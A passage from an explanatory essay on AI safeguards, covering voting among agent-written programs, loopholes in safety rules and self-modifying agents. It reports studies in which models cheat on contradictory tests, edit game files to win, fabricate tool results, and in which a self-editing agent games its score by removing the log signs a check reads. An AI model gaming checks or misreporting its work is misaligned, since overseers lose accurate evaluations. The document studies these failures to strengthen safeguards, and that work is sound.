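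Their own data also show that voting greatly reduced failures. A single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed about once per million inputs, based on their individual failure rates.

### The same problem given to coding agents

For decades, the main obstacle to N-version programming was the cost of writing everything several times. AI coding agents have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five agent products with 23 AI models and had each combination write the program from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

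Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 faulty programs, 121 had identical sets of failing inputs.

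Most of this came from one geometric calculation. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be far larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two contains them all, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

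Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity seems to explain a smaller error, over how to measure an angle when rounding matters, but it hardly explains the circle error. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question, and the agents answered it with a plausible formula for something else. A better specification might have warned them, but its author would have had to foresee the mistake.

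To see whether voting would help, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs. The average fell from 387 failures per million for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 0.45 times per million. The chance that at least two of three programs fail would then be about 3*p*², where *p* = 0.000387 is the chance that one program fails and 3 is the number of possible pairs.

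| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

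Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about 17 and the agents' by a factor of three. This shows the difference between the groups better than the number of joint failures, which exceeded the prediction by a factor of about ten for the students and about four for the agents. The agents look more independent by that measure, but it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

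The agents' average also combines two very different results. Of the 17,296 groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 failed about 415 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. If two programs in a group share a mistake, they outvote the third whenever the mistake affects their output.

Much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures per million, not very far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting is still useful, because a buyer who picks one program may pick the bad one, which 200 acceptance tests had not exposed.

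This evidence all comes from a single problem from the 1980s with a geometric trap in it. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of software may behave differently and that a second run of the same agents would give different counts. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, recalculated the joint failures for each language and got slightly different numbers, but the same large excess over chance.

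### One model or several

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used far more problems. They had twelve AI models solve 224 moderately difficult programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then put the rest into groups of three and five and had each group vote.

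Their main measure divides the improvement from voting by the improvement it would have brought if failures were independent. For example, if voting raised reliability by three percentage points and independence would have raised it by seven, the score would be 3/7, or about 0.43. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three, a score of 0.43, and 0.91 for groups of five, a score of 0.44. Voting therefore achieved about the same share of the possible gain with five programs as with three.

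The important comparison for single-author safeguards is between groups of programs written by different models and groups written by one model. The single-model groups scored 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Mixing models made much more difference than mixing languages, and changing the prompt style made almost none. An AI builder that writes a safeguard in Python and its backup in Rust, and is told to be creative the second time, therefore gains less from these changes than it may seem.

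The single-model groups were nevertheless right slightly more often, at 0.92 against 0.90 for groups of three. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which let through more programs from strong models, so many single-model groups were made up of good programs. A builder who wants the most reliable answer may do better to use the best model once, since the strongest mixed pair reached 0.97 and one of its members reached 0.98 alone.

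They also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task was to work out how values on a grid connect, and the programs used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Differences in behaviour can therefore hide a shared misunderstanding until some input triggers it in all the programs at once.

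The study's independent baseline assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, except in a separate analysis of extreme inputs. Nogueira and colleagues list this as a limitation. Some of the shortfall does come from tests that are hard for every program, but it belongs in the measurement because such tests make separately written programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Nogueira and colleagues also did not test the largest and most capable models, which is a more serious limitation. In their data, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed alike.

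### What the shortfall means in practice

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are not independent enough for the method. Their findings barely conflict, since both groups found that voting reduced failures on average and that there were far more joint failures than expected by chance.

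The two studies differ mostly in what they compare voting with. Voting beats an average program in both studies but doesn't beat the best one, since no mixed group beat the best model in one study and 27 programs never failed in the other. The right comparison depends on whether the builder can tell in advance which program is best. A builder with good tests can, and would probably do better to spend the money on more tests than on voting. For a builder without good tests, voting is useful protection against having picked a bad program.

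Airbus has used separately written flight-control programs for decades. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues had found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design in systems built this way, but they thought there was too little evidence to show how much the duplication had contributed. Boeing decided against separately written programs for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch errors in the requirements.

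Boeing's reason points to a limit of all these experiments, which measured how well programs met a fixed specification and so could not detect mistakes in the specification itself. Every version that correctly follows a wrong specification will fail on the affected inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 1 on those inputs, and adding versions does not help. If such mistakes are as common as the National Research Council committee believed, a real system would gain less from voting than the experiments measured.

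The experiments also favor redundancy because almost all the programs in them had different authors. A designer who writes every layer interprets the requirement once and carries that interpretation into each one. Knight and Leveson noticed this in an earlier experiment that used three specifications in different languages. They considered the specifications independent only in syntax, because one person had written all three. No experiment here directly compares human authors who write every layer with authors who write one each. The nearest evidence is the low scores of the single-model groups, which suggest that redundancy from one author helps roughly half to two-thirds as much as redundancy from several.

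### The purchasing agent's three safeguards

The purchasing agent's builder might argue that a ruinous order would have to get past the cap, the monitor and the shutdown routine. If each fails on 1% of purchases, multiplying the three rates gives one disaster per million purchases.

Suppose that 1% of purchases are on invoice, which the cap does not count because the builder was thinking only of card charges. The monitor's list of forbidden actions does not include ordering on credit, and the owner receives no alert, so has no reason to press the shutdown button. Each safeguard fails on 1% of purchases, as the builder estimated, but all three fail on the same purchases, which makes a joint failure 10,000 times as common as multiplying the three rates suggests. This is a common-mode failure caused by the builder's assumption that purchases are card charges, so checking the three pieces of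 code for a shared component would not reveal it.

The builder could ask a different AI model to write a second cap from the same sentence, "at most $100 a day". A payment would go through only if both caps allowed it. This would be worth doing for card payments, because it would probably catch a coding slip like the Yakima counter, which the second model would be unlikely to repeat in the same place. It might do nothing about invoices, because the sentence doesn't mention them and the second model may interpret "spend" as the builder did. Also, if each cap wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate payments, the two together will refuse up to 2%, and the owner may be tempted to loosen them.

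A limit set by the bookkeeper on the office's bank account would add more protection. The account records all money that leaves it, whatever the agent's code calls the payment, so the builder's idea of spending doesn't affect what is counted. But the limit would act only when the invoice fell due, and by then the office would already owe the money. To prevent the debt, the office would have to tell its suppliers not to accept orders on credit from the agent.

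The stranger deciding about the company card therefore learns little from the number of safeguards. She would do better to list the ways money can leave the office and check which safeguards would respond to each. The original agent has one safeguard for card payments, the cap, and none for invoiced orders.

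## How are loopholes in safety rules found?

A loophole is behaviour that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, such as an order on invoice that gets past the purchasing agent's spending cap. Authors find some loopholes by rereading their rules. People or programs that gain from getting past a rule tend to find others.

### Rule and purpose

Let R be the rule, G its purpose, and B the set of everything the system could do. The loopholes are then

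L = {*b* in B : *b* passes R and *b* fails G}.

The opposite fault is a behaviour that serves G but fails R, such as a legitimate payment that the cap blocks. Builders usually hear about blocked payments quickly because somebody complains, but nobody complains about a loophole until it does damage.

A safety rule usually has loopholes, because it can refer only to things that a program can measure and that somebody thought to write down, while the goal behind it has no such limits. Suppose an office wants to limit its total losses from an agent that makes payments, and the builder writes the rule as a cap of $100 per payment. The agent could then make 19 payments of $95 in an afternoon, spending $1,805 without breaking the rule, because the code checks each payment separately.

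Many purposes are matters of degree, so a pass-or-fail definition doesn't quite fit them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two scores instead, one for the true goal and one for the proxy, the measure that stands in for it. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies (complete ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

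where J is the average total score. In other words, the proxy prefers the worse policy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one, although it scores some results as equal when they aren't. If it counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values those two rooms together twice as much. Leaving something out of a rule is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

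Skalse and colleagues also prove that no omission is harmless if the system can choose its actions with any probabilities. Every pair of scores is then hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one never varies. This is because each score is a sum over the system's actions, weighted by how often it takes them. By slightly changing how often it takes each action, the system can almost always raise one score while lowering the other.

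This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy can count as hackable even if it gives the worse policy a higher score only in cases that no system ever reaches, or only by a trivial amount. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than some base policy, such as typical human driving, would. For the purchasing agent, the base policy might be the clerk who used to do the ordering. An agent that occasionally overspent by a dollar might still do better than the clerk, but one that spent $1,805 in an afternoon probably wouldn't.

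### Why a search finds what an author misses

An author checks a rule against the cases he has in mind. Random tests can find loopholes outside those cases, but slowly. If one behaviour in a million is a loophole, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. A 95% chance would take about three million tests.

A search that rewards passing R cheaply can find a loophole much faster than random testing. Suppose a behaviour consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which makes about a million possible behaviours, and exactly one is a loophole. Suppose also that each choice leading towards it makes the task a little cheaper. A program that changes one choice at a time and keeps every change that saves money will reach the loophole in at most 20 trials, even if nobody tells it to look for loopholes. But if the saving appears only once all 20 choices are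 right, getting some of them right saves nothing, and the program does no better than random testing.

A search therefore most easily finds loopholes that save effort gradually. Many loopholes do, because the rule exists to forbid something convenient. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) add in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification, when a poorer one would have stayed closer to what the designer wanted. A rule that worked for one system may therefore fail for a more capable successor, even if nobody has changed the rule.

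### Loopholes that AI systems have found

By 2020, Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of systems that met their stated objective without doing what their designers intended. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it circled the same targets and never finished the race. In another example, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

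A collection like this shows that the problem is common but can't show how often it occurs, because nobody records the runs in which nothing odd happened. Measuring the rate requires a second score that the system can't see. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already built small test worlds with a hidden performance function that measured whether the agent behaved as intended. More recent studies apply similar ideas to language models.

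In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested models in a way meant to distinguish exploiting an instruction from misunderstanding it. They told each model to keep as many objects (such as gold rings) as possible, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Handing over one ring arguably satisfies the request, though the user almost certainly wanted more. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000. When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time.

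The researchers also wrote tax laws and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". They ran each case twice, swapping the payoffs the second time, so a model that always read the rule the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger models tended to change their reading to get the better payoff, though even Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best at this, fell far short of doing it every time. The tax results are harder to interpret because several models answered that the government would prefer people to pay less. In all these trials the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, so the results show what the models could do with an ambiguous rule but are weaker evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

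Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by violating it, and they counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks, based on bugs in real multi-file programs, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems.

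Rates like these depend heavily on test conditions. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played a game in which they could make a move, quit or edit the game's files. Averaged over several prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini edited files in 37.1% of runs, DeepSeek's r1 in 27.5% and OpenAI's o1 in 17.5%. None of the three edited files with a blank prompt, but o1 edited them in 63% of runs with a prompt labelled "creative".

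In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 larger jobs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself. Hidden tests combined these features, as the specification required. Nearly all the programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for jobs whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

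Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much hacking occurred. An agent that tries to make the features work together and fails will leave the same gap without exploiting anything. Their finding that weaker models had larger gaps fits this explanation. The distinction matters little in practice to a buyer who has only the visible test results, which make the program look better than it is in either case.

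Stronger models' smaller gaps in *SpecBench* seem to contradict Krakovna and colleagues, who expected better optimisers to find more loopholes. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The results probably differ because the *SpecBench* tasks had an honest solution, which stronger models more often managed to write. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that every model they tested exploited the rules at a non-negligible rate in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Training models to reason by rewarding successful attempts raised the rate substantially, while giving them more room to reason raised it only slightly.

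### Faults in benchmark graders

A benchmark is a set of problems with a grader, usually a program, that marks the answers. The benchmark's own builder writes this check, and in two prominent cases the builder later counted the faults.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped curate and published in August 2024, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Before publication, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82). These faults had remained in the published benchmark for 18 months.

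Most of these faults made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details, such as a function name, that the problem didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem didn't specify. The audit examined problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, which o3 would pass more often. This selection also means that 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems show that at least about 16% of all 500 are faulty.

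OpenAI also came across something close to a loophole. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it mentioned a detail that was in the software's release notes but not in the problem. OpenAI concluded that the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. A model that recalls a solution passes the test without showing the bug-fixing skill the test is meant to measure.

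FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed every problem, but according to Epoch AI, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) gives 7% as the error rate estimated at release. It adds that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative figure for the error rate.

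The true share was much higher than the original estimate of 7%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The revision of 12 June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, the main collection was completed in February 2025 and the hardest problems in June 2025. If so, the errors went uncorrected for over 15 months in the main collection and over 11 in the hardest set. The 42% may include less serious errors than the 7% did, but even a third is more than four times the original estimate.

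OpenAI and Epoch deserve credit for finding the faults in their own test problems, which experts had reviewed before release. OpenAI found them by examining problems that a strong model kept failing, and Epoch by having AI systems help recheck the collection. Both had reason to look, because people were using the scores to judge frontier models. A builder has much less reason to look for faults in a spending cap that nobody has yet got past.

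### Looking before release

A builder can look for loopholes before release by rereading the rule, doing a structured hazard analysis, hiring an outside red team (people whose job is to break the rule), or offering a bounty for each fault reported.

Rereading a rule takes little effort and catches slips, but the author reads it with the same understanding each time. A structured hazard analysis raises questions the author wouldn't otherwise think of. For each step, the analyst works through a fixed list, asking what would happen if the step occurred too often, too late, only in part or in the wrong order. With a limit of $100 per payment, asking about "too often" shows that repeated payments can total more than $100, and asking about "too late" brings up subscriptions that bill next month. The result depends on what the analysts include, and AECL's first analysis of the Therac-25 left out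 programming errors.

A red team succeeds only if the rule fails, so it has an incentive that the rule's author lacks. Its instructions can still limit what it finds. The agent that attacked Ganesan's sorting-network scorer concentrated on invalid solutions and missed the reversed range, whereas models that were only searching for high scores had exploited his earlier scoring programs. A builder can look for loopholes by running this kind of search against the rule in a test environment and measuring G separately. *SpecBench* does much the same for coding agents with its hidden tests.

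Bounties for finding loopholes attract people with more varied ideas than any team the builder could hire, and the builder pays only for results. But bounty hunters tend to look where faults are easy to find, and a month without reports may only mean that nobody looked. They also need access to the material they are checking. Epoch had an error-bounty programme for FrontierMath, but Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, and its AI-assisted review, rather than the bounty programme, exposed the scale of the errors.

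These cases can't be used to rank the four methods because they involve different rules and different amounts of effort. For the purchasing agent, the builder could go through the hazard questions in an afternoon, then give an outsider a test account and offer a reward for getting more than $100 out of it in a day.

### When patching works

Fixing each loophole as it turns up, as a builder might fix an ordinary bug, helps but may not eventually produce a sound rule. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. On another set, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks. Making the test files read-only stopped models from editing them but left other kinds of cheating possible. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating,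 but the models then did worse on the unaltered tasks.

SWE-bench has a similar history. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, and when OpenAI abandoned it, the company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found that about 30% had faults serious enough to misrepresent how well models performed.

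Whether patching ever finishes depends on how many new loopholes each patch opens. As a rough model, suppose a rule starts with *n* loopholes, and each patch closes one and opens *r* new ones on average. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total number of patches is *n*/(1 − *r*). Ten loopholes would take 20 patches on average if *r* is 0.5, and 100 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

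Patching is most likely to finish when the set of possible behaviours is small and fixed. If patches only forbid things, and nothing new becomes possible, every patch shrinks L and the work must end. For example, if the purchasing agent may place one order a day, chosen from ten fixed packages at each of five suppliers, it has 50 possible orders and the builder can check them all. Skalse and colleagues found a similar result for scores, showing that any finite set of policies with different true results has at least one useful proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though the builder's own proxy may not have this property.

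An agent that can sign up with new suppliers and use new payment services has no such fixed list. Its builder will also need to make exceptions, and each exception permits something the rule used to forbid. For example, the builder might exempt subscriptions the owner has approved from the spending cap, so that a large annual bill can go through. A later upgrade to the same subscription would then escape the cap too. Proving that the code applies the exemption correctly wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the exemption itself. Similarly, Epoch AI says that a machine-checked mathematical proof can be trusted only if somebody has stated the problem correctly.

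The builder could avoid most of this patching by limiting the agent to its 50 orders, but then the office would have little need for an agent, because it could set up the same purchases as standing orders.

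## What changes when a system can rewrite its own safeguards?

Every patch creates a new version of a system, but the tests that justified its safeguards ran on an older one. Evidence about version *n* supports version *n* + 1 only if someone shows that the change did not affect anything the evidence depended on, or gathers the evidence again. This version problem affects any builder that revises its work, including a company updating its own safety policy, but a system that modifies itself may face it several times a day.

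Suppose the purchasing agent's spending cap has passed a thorough test. To speed up ordering, the agent then patches its payment code to update the logged total once an hour instead of after every payment. The cap's code is unchanged, but it relies on the logged total, which may now be an hour old. The agent could therefore make ten payments of $95 before the first one counts toward the cap. Comparing the cap's code with the tested copy would not reveal this, because the test result also depended on the payment code and the log.

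AECL made a similar mistake when it moved the Therac-20's code to a machine without the Therac-20's separate circuits.

The obvious remedy is to repeat every test after every change, which works quite well for small programs. This is harder for an agent like Hope, which changes its code nearly seven times a day. The tests also still cover only what somebody thought to test.

### What can change, and what a gate does

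An agent that can edit its own safeguards can also change its checks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into the underlying model, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. For the purchasing agent, a change to each part could undermine different evidence.

| Part | Possible change | Evidence it could undermine |
|---|---|---|
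| Weights | Further training on its own past orders | Any test of how the model responds |
| Memory | A saved note that trusted suppliers need no checks | Tests that started with an empty memory |
| Tools | A new payment service | Tests of the cap on the old service |
| Workflow code | Several helper agents that order at once | Tests of one agent working alone |
| Checks | A shorter list of forbidden actions | Earlier passes under the longer list |

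Freezing a system's weights therefore does not prevent it from changing its behavior. Most of the systems described below change their behavior a great deal without ever changing their weights.

A gate is the check that accepts or rejects a proposed modification. In the survey's model, the gate scores each candidate for usefulness and separately checks whether it has the safety evidence needed to authorise it. The gate can also leave the system unchanged. If it uses only the usefulness score, it can accept a change even though the assumptions that made the old version safe no longer hold.

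Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposes what is probably the strictest condition for self-modification. A program may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function, which measures what it is trying to achieve. The same rule covers rewrites of the utility function, so the program cannot switch to a new one just because it is easier to satisfy. But this means the program rejects even good changes if it cannot prove they are useful, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about its own proofs.

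### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. It relies on testing instead of proof, because most changes to a practical AI system cannot be proven beneficial.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and have few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own code.
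3. The system discards the new version if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
4. The surviving versions attempt 10 benchmark tasks. Those that do well enough attempt 50 more, and the best go on to a total of 200.
5. The new version joins the archive with its score, and every version in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

The underlying AI model stays frozen, and the agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of that benchmark's 500 problems, so the score is somewhat unreliable. But the same version improved from 14.2% to 28.9% on another benchmark, so it had probably become a better programmer.

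Two ancestors of the best-scoring version scored worse than their own parents. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended the lineage that produced the best result, which supports using lenient gates when only a benchmark score is at stake.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes (closed environments that protect the host computer) with time limits, and monitored the changes. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour. However, the scores measured only coding, so a version that dropped a safeguard but kept its coding ability would still have entered the archive.

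In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's results without running the tool. In one case it described six passing tests that had never run. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided such fabrications, and hid the scoring functions from the agent while it edited itself.

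One version reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. The logs no longer contained the signs the check relied on, so the check had nothing to detect. Another version, which had partly solved the problem without exploiting the score, came second with 1.67. The score therefore ranked a worse version above a better one, which is what Skalse and colleagues mean by a hackable score.

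The scoring functions were intact, but they read logs written by code that the agent could edit. The purchasing agent's cap has the same weakness, since the total it reads can become wrong even if the cap's code doesn't change. A gate's records therefore need protection as well as its rules, and the gate should treat a missing record as a failure. Hiding the scoring functions helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of exploit more often when the agent could read them.

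### When the editing procedure changes too

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for turning test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* makes that procedure part of the program the agent can edit, so the agent can also improve how it improves itself.

An editing procedure developed on some tasks seems to work on a different one. The researchers took agents that had developed on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to grading olympiad-level mathematics. They then froze each agent's editing procedure and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. The best graders had a median test score of 0.63, against 0.0 for those produced by the initial procedure. Moving only the editing procedure gave 0.62.

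A system that can rewrite its own safeguards may also be able to rewrite the procedure it uses to edit them. After watching a hundred changes, a reviewer might conclude that the system makes small edits and leaves its logs alone. If the system has since rewritten its editing procedure, those changes are weaker evidence about the next one.

Behaviour can also shift quickly between versions. According to one agent's notes on its own progress, version 64 accepted 53% of the papers it reviewed and was right about 61% of them. Version 66 accepted 94% and was right about 52% of them. The agent caught this through its own records and planned a correction. A mistake that doesn't lower a recorded score would be harder to catch that way.

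In the main experiments, the agent did not control the evaluation or the selection of parents. The researchers say this improves stability and safety, but they list it as a limitation and report preliminary runs in which the selection rule could change. They hid the final test tasks from the agents but acknowledge that this does not rule out gaming the scores used during development.

### What happens to safety in practice

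A mistake that an AI system saves can harm its work on later tasks. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes in a library for reuse. Mistaken beliefs saved in the library carried over to later tasks, just as useful skills did. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with the library it had built itself, and 60.6% with one that another model had built.

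The loss of 4.5 points is small, and the libraries usually helped. They added 12 percentage points on average where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without a library. Wang and colleagues could make these comparisons because a separate judge graded the final programs on test cases the agent never saw and ignored any success the programs reported. An agent that judged itself by a mistaken belief in its library would not notice the mistake.

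Self-modification can also make an agent more willing or more able to do harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, on risky computer tasks before and after self-modification. The agent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, with the largest increase for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%. It stayed at zero for social media and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for reCAPTCHA tests, which websites use to keep out bots.

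Each category seems to contain few tasks (one starting figure, 8.3%, is 1 in 12), so the total is more reliable than the figure for any one category. Some of the rise may also reflect greater skill, if the modified agent could finish harmful tasks that it had previously tried and failed to complete. That would still be a reason to repeat the safety tests.

The same study measured four models before and after they trained themselves on data they had generated. On three safety benchmarks, all twelve scores fell, by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points. The drop was much larger on a test of whether models refuse to write or run risky code, where one model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

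An agent can become less safe even without harmful experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents did simulated household tasks and saved only experience from harmless ones. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often attacks on the agents succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first, then levelled off, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

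Task scores can improve even as safety declines. In *SEABench* (2026), agents completed 340 of 720 tasks after modifying themselves, compared with 257 before, but some became less safe. A gate that approves changes based on task completion can therefore miss a decline in safety. Because the tests were designed to find cases where pressure from users or the environment leads to unsafe changes, the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

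*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that adding safeguards to the selection of changes halved the rate of harmful changes accepted, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0.0% to 16.5%. Rejecting a change can also be unsafe if the outside rules have changed, because the old version may be following one that no longer applies.

### Small error rates over many changes

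Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 unsafe proposals is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If an agent proposed changes as often as Hope commits them, an office would see about 2,000 proposals in ten months. If 5% were unsafe, that would be about 100 unsafe changes. Keeping the chance of accepting at least one of them to 1% would require a gate that wrongly accepts only about one unsafe change in 10,000. This calculation may be optimistic, because an agent that keeps revising a rejected change is not making independent attempts and may be searching for a version that the gate accepts.

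Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep this risk bounded forever without stopping all progress. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … to be finite, and

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … to be infinite.

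Scrivens calls these the dual conditions. A constant δₙ of 1% fails the first condition, because the sum grows by one every 100 proposals. If δₙ = 0.01/n², the infinite sum is about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most about 1.6%. The second condition rules out gates that stay safe by eventually rejecting everything.

Scrivens's main theorem states that a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe cannot meet both conditions, given these assumptions:

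- The features that the gate examines overlap, so any set of values that safe changes can have with positive probability is also possible for unsafe ones. They must also not separate the two groups too sharply (a Rényi divergence between them has to be finite).
- δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1.
- The mix of safe and unsafe proposals stays the same over time, and changes are continuous, as changes to weights are.

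The proof first shows that tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. Tightening δₙ therefore also lowers the limit on tₙ, the share of safe changes a gate can accept. For example, if δₙ = 0.01/n² and β = 0.75, then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^1.5. Those terms have a finite sum, so the expected number of safe changes accepted is finite, however long the system runs.

Scrivens calculates the best that such a gate could do for a limited number of proposals. The table assumes that the gate receives one number for each change, and that these numbers follow two bell curves, one for safe changes and one for unsafe changes, set one standard deviation apart. The gate may use up a total δ of 1.

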